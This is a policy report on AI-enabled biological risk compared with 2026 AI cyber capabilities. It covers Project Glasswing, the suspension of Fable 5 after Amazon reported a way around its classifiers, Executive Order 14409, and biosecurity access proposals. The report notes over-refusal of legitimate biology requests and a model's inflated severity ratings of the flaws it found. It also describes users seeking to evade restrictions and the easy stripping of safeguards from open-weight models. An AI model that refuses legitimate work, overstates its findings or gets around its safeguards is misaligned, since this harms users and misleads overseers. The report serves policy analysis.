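# Preparing for AI-enabled biological threats as governments prepare for AI cyber threats: testing, access and responsibility

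## What AI-enabled biological risk means and why it is compared with cyber risk

AI-enabled biological risk is the danger that people will use artificial intelligence to deliberately make or spread a disease-causing organism or a toxin. A biological weapon may be a virus, a bacterium, a fungus or a poison from a living thing, such as ricin from castor beans. Nerve agents and other synthetic poisons count as chemical weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses "biosecurity" to mean preventing the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition or release of harmful biological agents. Biosafety concerns accidents in legitimate research.

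Much of the science involved is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Dawn Bloxwich's team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a Financial Times article from September 2026, she points out that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind an antidote or a vaccine. Removing biology from a model would therefore make it much less useful to doctors and drug researchers. So most of the argument is about which abilities are dangerous enough to restrict, and for whom.

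### Two kinds of AI, and the agents that connect them

Frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can summarise a scientific paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. Biological design tools are specialised models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological sequences. One of them, Evo 2, was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA, whereas chatbots are trained mainly on text.

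*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early paper that distinguished language models from biological design tools, predicted that language models would mainly make existing knowledge and capabilities available to more people. Design tools can produce things not found in nature. Researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. This is still far from creating a human disease, and according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet used AI to design a new human pathogen from start to finish and confirmed the result by experiment.

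Using design tools has usually required expertise in both biology and computing. The user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare the inputs, write scripts, interpret the output and pass it to the next tool. An AI agent can do some of this work. An agent is a frontier model with planning, memory and access to other software, which lets it carry out a long task with little supervision.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, issued a brief on 31 July 2026, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, which describes two ways AI agents and biological tools together could add to the danger. They may lower the barriers to entry, because a person who could never have run a design tool can ask an AI agent to run it, which requires no advance in biology. They may also increase the maximum possible harm by helping already skilled people design or optimise biological agents that would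 otherwise have been impractical to make.

The evidence for these two claims is uneven. The Frontier Model Forum supports its claim about barriers with a June 2026 evaluation by RAND, a US think tank, in which agents managed the first steps of choosing and operating biological tools. Its claim about the ceiling of harm rests mostly on what experts, many of them at its own member companies, think could happen. Its practical advice is sound whether or not these claims are correct. Evaluators should test models and tools together, because a pair may do what neither can do alone. Developers should also monitor what an agent does across tool calls, code and data access, because a single question and answer may look harmless. Safeguards inside an individual tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or get around them.

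Many of these tools are also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, so their developers can neither withdraw nor monitor them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, cites a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The study's detailed sample was 57 tools, so these percentages represent about 13 and 8 tools. That is a small sample for a claim about the whole field, though a separate survey of 375 biological tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

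### From intent to attack

Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, calls getting information out of a model "one small step on what would be a long pathway". Broadly, the pathway has five stages. The attacker first plans, which includes choosing an agent and learning what the work involves, and then acquires materials such as biological samples, equipment or synthetic DNA. Next, the attacker has to build and test the agent in a laboratory, produce enough of it in a usable form, and release it so that it reaches the intended victims. Guerra sees technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout, and failure at any stage can end the attempt.

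AI affects some of these stages more than others, largely because people can write down some of the knowledge involved but learn other skills at the bench. Similarly, a recipe gives the quantities and oven temperature, but a first-time baker still misjudges dough that an experienced baker can tell is wrong by touch. Laboratory work requires many such judgements, and researchers call the skill behind them tacit knowledge.

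One of the field's main disagreements is how much protection tacit knowledge still gives. Models have become good at answering questions about laboratory problems. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialised troubleshooting questions, the leading model got 43.8% right, while virologists answering within their own areas of expertise got 22.1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models can now help in real time through audio and video, which is closer to the help a colleague in the laboratory could give. But a correct answer does not guarantee that the user can carry out the experiment, and trials with novices have so far shown more help with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues still count physical execution as a substantial barrier, though they also cite an analysis arguing that the field overstates it.

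### Uplift, and who gets it

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI model than with other resources, such as the internet alone. Suppose 20 of 100 novices complete a harmless laboratory exercise using only the internet, and 30 of another 100 complete it using the internet and a model. The uplift is ten percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. If the same model raises the number of trained biologists who succeed from 80 to 90 out of 100, the uplift is again ten percentage points, but the factor is only 1.125. A claim that AI makes people "one and a half times better" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the people were and how well they did without it.

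Uplift on one task also differs from uplift on the whole pathway. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each of the five stages, and the stages were independent, the chance of completing all five would be about 3% (0.5⁵). A model that only made planning certain to succeed would double this to about 6%. A model that raised the chance of success at every stage from 50% to 60% would bring it to nearly 8%. Modest help at every stage can therefore matter more than perfect help with planning alone. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the real stages are not independent, since a good plan makes the laboratory work easier.

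Researchers cannot measure the full risk directly because that would require someone to build a weapon. Even partial tests can raise problems under national security laws and the Biological Weapons Convention, and can create information hazards, which are risks that arise from spreading true information. Researchers therefore tend to use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and infer the full risk from the results.

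Uplift depends heavily on who is asking. A novice gains access to information and advice but may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, and still has to do the physical work. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more, because that person can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, which helps it act on the information. Insiders, who already work in a laboratory or company, pose a different problem because they may have passed the identity checks and hold the permissions on which other safeguards rely.

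States already have advanced abilities, so AI may improve theirs by a smaller proportion than it improves newcomers'. The improvement could still matter more in absolute terms, because states can combine AI with specialist staff, unpublished data and advanced laboratories. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, argues that AI used by such organisations amplifies expertise instead of replacing it. According to the Guardian's account of her view, relayed in Romanian in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, experts regard well-equipped organisations as the more immediate risk. Others worry more about newcomers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the question as unsettled.

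Who the attacker is likely to be affects which defences are worth paying for. Guerra thinks safeguards on a model might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state with a weapons programme. Against a state, she puts more hope in detecting an attack early and identifying who carried it out.

### How developers guard a model

Developers of frontier models combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and the model's answers and block any that look dangerous. They also monitor accounts, since a pattern across many conversations can reveal more than any one of them. Each safeguard can make mistakes. Over-refusal, a model's refusal of legitimate requests because they resemble dangerous ones, mostly affects working biologists, and developers have sometimes accepted a good deal of it. Fable,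 the leading model of the AI company Anthropic, redirects most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that the company considers safer in those fields. According to CBN's *AI Company Reports Attempts to Create Bioweapons and Malicious Cyberattacks*, Anthropic said it could not guarantee that its newest models were unable to help create a biological weapon, so it restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions. These safeguards don't carry over well to open-weight models. Guerra's team found that removing the safeguards from several of them was cheap and easy.

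### What has not happened

As of mid-October 2026, there is no publicly known case of a biological attack that AI made possible. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, said in a speech on 13 October that this was the misuse of AI he gave the most weight, and described it as "not yet realised". LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* and CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reported the speech. He distinguished the risk that less sophisticated actors could gain dangerous knowledge, which he said had also not yet appeared, from the risk that AI could generate pathogens nobody has seen before. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project, bought materials or released a pathogen on its own.

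Indian police investigated an alleged plot in 2025 in which a doctor and others used chatbots and AI search tools to look for information about ricin. It is unclear whether the answers helped them. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in countries it did not name had tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some users had looked for ways around the model's restrictions, which is a warning sign, but legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics and develop vaccines. CBN's headline, which calls these cases attempts to create bioweapons, goes further than the evidence.

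Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis. He thinks this could change as models built for biology improve. Data on how states use AI is often classified, so the public record is a poor guide to what governments do.

### Why people compare biology with cyber

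The comparison with cyber risk comes from the events of 2026. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws, alarmed governments in the spring, and the company's Project Glasswing gave selected defenders access to it first. Like biological capabilities, cyber capabilities are dual-use, because attackers and the engineers who repair software can use the same method to find a flaw. In both fields, a private company may be the first to learn that a new model has dangerous capabilities.

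Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, told the Financial Times that he and his colleagues expect "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio" within a year. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risk, notes that a jump in cyber ability is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take slow and expensive laboratory experiments. A biological Mythos moment might therefore occur without anyone being sure that it had. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, sees no scientific consensus yet on the size of the risk, but considers both scientists and policymakers unprepared for it.

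This raises three policy questions, the first of which is who tests a model before release. Many developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards must apply. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) calls the frameworks that contain these thresholds an essential tool for managing severe risks. A threshold is useful only if tests can reliably show whether a model has reached it, and a company that tests its own model has an interest in the result.

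Another question is who gets a new capability first. Vaccine developers and public health laboratories could use a head start. The usual proposal for giving them one is managed access, which limits a capability to users whose identity, purpose and security someone has checked. This requires somebody to decide who counts as a legitimate user. There is also the question of which institution is responsible for the result, including who has the authority to act when a test goes badly and who has to explain the decision if a publicly released model, or a capability given to a few trusted users, helps the wrong person.

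## How companies and governments responded to AI cyber capabilities in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The company attributed the model's cyber abilities to its skill at reasoning and writing code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the model and a programme for sharing it with defenders, reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

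These were a company's claims about its own product. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, provided an official check.

### What the official tests found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that AISI ran. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

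Each of these challenges tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps, so AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, a simulation built around the computers that run industrial equipment.

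The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because no staff defended them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

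A month later AISI tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to read much into the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. Finishing Cooling Tower is clearer evidence of progress, because no model had done it before.

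### Project Glasswing

Anthropic reasoned that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities, and that attackers would get some of them. If the people who maintain important software could use Mythos Preview first, they could find and repair flaws before attackers had such models.

Anthropic began with eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code for flaws and testing their systems by attacking them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short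 piece of text). It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic published that report early, on 22 May. In this first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

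Outsiders could not check most of the partners' results, because publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The software industry usually waits 90 days after discovery to publish them, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

| Stage of the open-source scan, as of 22 May | Number |
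|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview reported, at all severities | 23,019 |
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical flaws that security firms or Anthropic had then assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that proved real | 1,587 |
| Assessed flaws that proved both real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had told maintainers about | 530 |
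| Flaws among those 530 that maintainers had patched | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that maintainers had asked to see before anyone assessed them, so they are not simply a subset of the assessed flaws. Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic pointed out that many were still within the 90-day window and that its count probably missed some patches. It also acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, users of a separate Anthropic security tool, which ran on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities.

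In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security technologist Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic publicity move, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. AISI's tests show Mythos clearly ahead of other models at attacking simulated networks, but that is a different task from finding unknown flaws in real software. Mozilla's comparison is more relevant, though it involved two versions of Firefox and perhaps different amounts of effort. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic was asking people to trust it is harder to answer.

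Nearly five months into Glasswing, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities, compared Anthropic's public records in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He counted 26,153 claimed findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's disclosure ledger and 202 were marked as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, and he could not reconcile the two figures. Claude had also rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while the maintainers of the same software gave those ratings to 51.3%. The ledger appears to cover flaws that Anthropic reported to other people's projects, so it is a poor guide to what Glasswing's partners repaired in their own code. But it suggests that the raw counts of serious flaws were too high, and that people were still checking and repairing flaws far more slowly than the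 model could report them.

Anthropic kept widening access. On 2 June it expanded Project Glasswing from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. On 6 October the company announced that members of the programme, which had begun by invitation, would move into its Cyber Verification Program, where security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

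### Why early access may not be enough

Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, two researchers on AI and cybersecurity, proposed something like Glasswing in 2025, with several of the same partners. In *Beyond Glasswing*, a 2026 article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, they argue that managed access gives defenders time but no plan for using it. They call this time an "adaptation buffer", the gap between the first demonstration of a dual-use capability and its wide availability. The buffer may be short, because past trends suggest that open-weight models trail the frontier by about eight months, and other states could develop or steal similar capabilities.

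They compare the buffer to a Covid-19 lockdown. China kept the virus out for two years, but its vaccines were weaker than those used in the West and too few elderly people took them, so many died when the restrictions ended. Similarly, a hospital that spends eight months without access to a new model or anyone to repair its systems is no safer when attackers get an equivalent model.

Ee and Kraprayoon instead propose promoting access as well as managing it, in three steps. First, governments would decide which defenders need help most, based on how many other organisations depend on them and how much harm their failure would cause. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then turn general-purpose models into tools that a water company, for example, can safely use, and test them on digital copies of its control systems. Finally, engineers would go into the organisations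 and help install the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an existing US programme that is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching security flaws in hospitals.

The figures from Glasswing support the central claim. Flaws had become easy to find, but there were too few people to confirm and repair them, and access to a better model does little by itself to solve that shortage. The argument is weaker on cost and on who would run such an effort. Ee and Kraprayoon offer no budget, noting only that losses from cybercrime already run to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. They also concede that managed access delays benefits for everyone outside the programme, makes a developer's claims harder to verify, and requires someone to choose the participants. OpenAI had offered its cyber models more widely than Anthropic, but with several levels of access and safeguards.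 In Ee and Kraprayoon's view, neither company had a concrete plan for the organisations that most needed help.

### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked many harmless cybersecurity requests to reduce the chance of missing dangerous ones. A week earlier President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary government review of models with advanced cyber abilities.

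The US government knew about the release in advance. Its staff, AISI and others had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It is less clear whether the government had approved the release. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had been notified several times and had not objected, but Anthropic later claimed that they had explicitly approved it.

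According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another subject on Thursday 11 June when he mentioned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Jassy added that the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models worried him. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its motives puzzled some observers. It may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

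Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest timeline of the next day. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable and Mythos, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Anthropic says a written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

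The account of the 90-minute demand comes from sources on Anthropic's side, who describe a telephone call from "the government". SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* presents the demand as a Commerce Department deadline for barring foreign nationals, but that requirement came several hours later, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter put both models under export controls. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would need a licence to provide them to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign national inside it. This included the company's own foreign employees.

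Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not order a worldwide shutdown. The controls took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it saw no other way to comply. According to Nolan's article, the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

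### Why the government acted

All the main accounts include Amazon's report. They differ over how serious its findings were, whether Anthropic refused to act on them, and what else worried the government.

An administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have bypassed the models' safeguards had raised national security concerns. The official said the models would have to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own systems. This explanation is as much about the government's defences as about any fault in the models.

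In an account summarised by Nolan, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls when he refused. A senior official criticised the company more harshly in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Several of the outlet's sources said the government had told Anthropic that the release would be the first test case for the new executive order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials also accused the company of failing to "honor" the order. But the order had given agencies until 1 August to design the review, so in June Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow.

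Suspicions about China may also have played a part. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. However, the White House told Axios that about two weeks earlier it had threatened export controls after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic described the entity as a global telecoms company and said Anthropic had removed its access without any such threat.

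Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. It denied refusing to fix anything, and said that Amazon's method had led Fable 5 to identify a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's staff later tested this, and the company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it.

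Fox Business, by contrast, described a workaround that opened up the model's full cyber abilities. The two accounts cannot both be right, and the narrower one is better supported because Anthropic named the models it had tested and others could repeat the comparison. However, Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, and the government explained itself largely through unnamed officials, so the public has seen much more of Anthropic's evidence than the government's.

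### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by the company's own measurements, blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISSI (then called CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the centre's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong, including the old safeguards, which were in place when the government forced the model offline.

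On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic promised government partners earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The proposed scale is based on how far a bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, the point Anthropic and the government had argued over by telephone.

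Lutnick's statement on the reversal referred to his office's work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, wording that suggests a licence. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what changes had satisfied his department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to both Axios and Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

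### What Executive Order 14409 contains

In late May the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical version of the order, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, identifies two notable changes. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in industry wanted to cut to 14, and the final version allows up to 30. Trump also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

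The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies its review to "covered frontier models", whose advanced cyber capabilities pass a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the review would cover only models with a meaningful step up in cyber ability, not each incremental version. Officials may intend to use it that way, but the order leaves the threshold to the classified process.

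Three departments had 60 days to set up the review: the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had to consult the Commerce Department's standards institute and several White House officials. Under the framework they were to design, a developer can:

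- ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the partners who receive early access.

The 30-day period in the order comes before release to trusted partners, although people often describe it as coming before public release. A company following the Glasswing pattern would therefore give access to the government first, then to selected defenders, and only later to the public. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, and it requires no gap between the partners' access and the public's. It also doesn't state what should happen if officials find something alarming during the review.

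The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq notes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic already had such a conflict. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused contract terms allowing all lawful uses of its models, and the company was challenging the label in court.

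Other parts of the order deal with repairing software. The order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, with voluntary help from AI companies and infrastructure operators, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It told CISA to issue directives on protecting civilian government systems and to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. These provisions are closer to the active help that Ee and Kraprayoon want than the 30-day review is, though the order provides no new money.

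Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. It does not remove the government's powers under other laws, although Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, reads it as a prohibition. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to require licences for two models. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". An administration official told the outlet that any future model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary review.

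The order does not mention biology. Its benchmarking process measures only cyber capabilities, its trusted partners are meant to strengthen cybersecurity, and it mentions hospitals only because of their computer networks. A model that gave dangerous help with pathogens but had ordinary hacking skills would therefore not be a covered frontier model. The opening section refers to "national security considerations" in general, but none of the order's instructions to agencies concerns biological threats.

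### What has happened to the order since

An official announced in August that the Trump administration had completed its AI framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agencies had met their 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

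There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, since a published test could guide attackers and tempt developers to train for it. The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker, because the order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified. Outsiders also need to know at least the framework's general terms to judge whether companies are taking part and whether officials treat them alike. By October, the Federation of American Scientists had proposed ways to strengthen the order, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

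### Institutions and company decisions

Anthropic alone decided to hold Mythos Preview back, and it chose the first users, the price and what to publish about the results. The order did not yet exist, and its review would have been voluntary. A less cautious company with the same model could have put it on sale in April, which is why SecureBio calls Glasswing an "ad hoc success". The Cyber Verification Program has made the arrangement more regular, but Anthropic still controls it and can change the terms. At the launch, the company suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might eventually be better placed to run the work.

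Governments already had relevant institutions when Mythos arrived. AISI had tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and could publish results that did not depend on the developer's word. CAISSI had an agreement with Anthropic to test models before release, and the Commerce Department had legal powers over exports. But governments had no agreed way to get from a test result to a decision. Government staff had spent weeks examining Fable 5's safeguards, yet a remark on an unrelated telephone call affected the model's availability more than their work did. Executive Order 14409 partly fills this gap by naming the official who decides whether a model is dangerous enough to review. The review is still voluntary for companies and covers only cyber capabilities.

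## The proposals to prepare for biology in the same way, and where the comparison fails

In August 2026 SecureBio proposed that the United States prepare for an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities before one appears. It saw the suspension of Fable 5 as a warning, because officials had rushed a decision about cyber capabilities, which experts understand fairly well. SecureBio thought rushing a decision about biology would be far more dangerous, because biological risk is harder to observe and measure. Its plan covers access for independent evaluators, standard tests, and a national rule on who can use advanced biological capabilities.

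### SecureBio's plan

Some developers already let outside organisations test their models for dangerous biological capabilities. However, access varies between companies, which often decide what the evaluators can test and are not required to act on the results. SecureBio proposes two incentives to change this. The federal government would require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys. Developers that submitted their models for testing and addressed the risks would also get a legal safe harbour, meaning some protection from liability if a model later contributed to harm.

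The purchasing rule would only affect companies that want to sell to the government, and a developer that gives its model away may not want to. The safe harbour could affect more developers, because any of them might be sued. Its value depends on how likely courts are to hold a developer responsible for what a user did, and on how demanding the tests are. If companies kept choosing the scope of the tests, a company could ask for an easy evaluation and get legal protection for it.

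Standard tests would help with this problem. If evaluators give every model the same test in the same configuration, they can compare scores between models and track changes over time. SecureBio wants federal incentives to produce a wider range of tests than its own. It evaluates models itself and would probably get more work from such a policy, which is a reason to want several competing evaluators. Virginia has taken a first step with a 2026 law that required the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems against safety benchmarks and give a seal of approval to those that passed.

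The third part of the plan is a national standard that would keep advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default. Today each company decides who gets access. Some restrict whole categories of users, and others release their models openly.

One argument for a common rule is that people can switch between models. The Irish Times reported University of Cambridge research which found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosives. The research did not concern biology, but it suggests that strict rules at one company may send users to another. An American rule would have a similar weakness, because users could switch to Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

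SecureBio does not specify how anyone would verify users. Two other proposals cover verification in more detail, though both are mainly about biological design tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access, with guidance on how risky each tool is, who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify that. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) borrows from the rules that make banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. In the first of its three tiers, research institutions would vouch for users.

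Feldman and colleagues prefer checking people to checking content because nobody can yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar biological sequence will do. A filter that looks for known dangers can therefore miss a new one. This is a good reason to add identity checks, but institutions can vouch for the wrong person. Neither proposal can do much about tools already released for anyone to download.

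SecureBio acknowledges that policymakers would still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold, what should happen next and whether some capabilities need firm limits. Anthropic and the government argued about similar questions in June. Better tests would have given them more evidence, but would not have determined who had the final say.

### The Economist's harder line

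The Economist took a harder line in an unsigned editorial in May 2026, arguing that some models can never be safe in public hands and that access must be limited until new safeguards exist. This answered a question that SecureBio left open three months later.

The difference matters in practice for anyone who is not a verified user. Under SecureBio's rule, the public could still use a powerful model with its advanced biological capabilities blocked, much as Fable 5 is a more restricted version of Mythos 5. If The Economist is right, no public version of some models would be safe enough, because someone would eventually get around the restrictions. Amazon's report of a bypass in Fable 5 shows why people worry about this, although that bypass seems to have been minor.

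Withholding a model permanently is hard to defend, since nobody knows how good safeguards will become. Limiting access until they improve is more reasonable, but if open-weight models continue to trail the frontier by about eight months, as Ee and Kraprayoon estimate, withholding a model can only delay public access to its capabilities. Whether the delay justifies restricting legitimate researchers depends on what defenders can do in the meantime, which differs between biology and cybersecurity.

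### Patching software and protecting bodies

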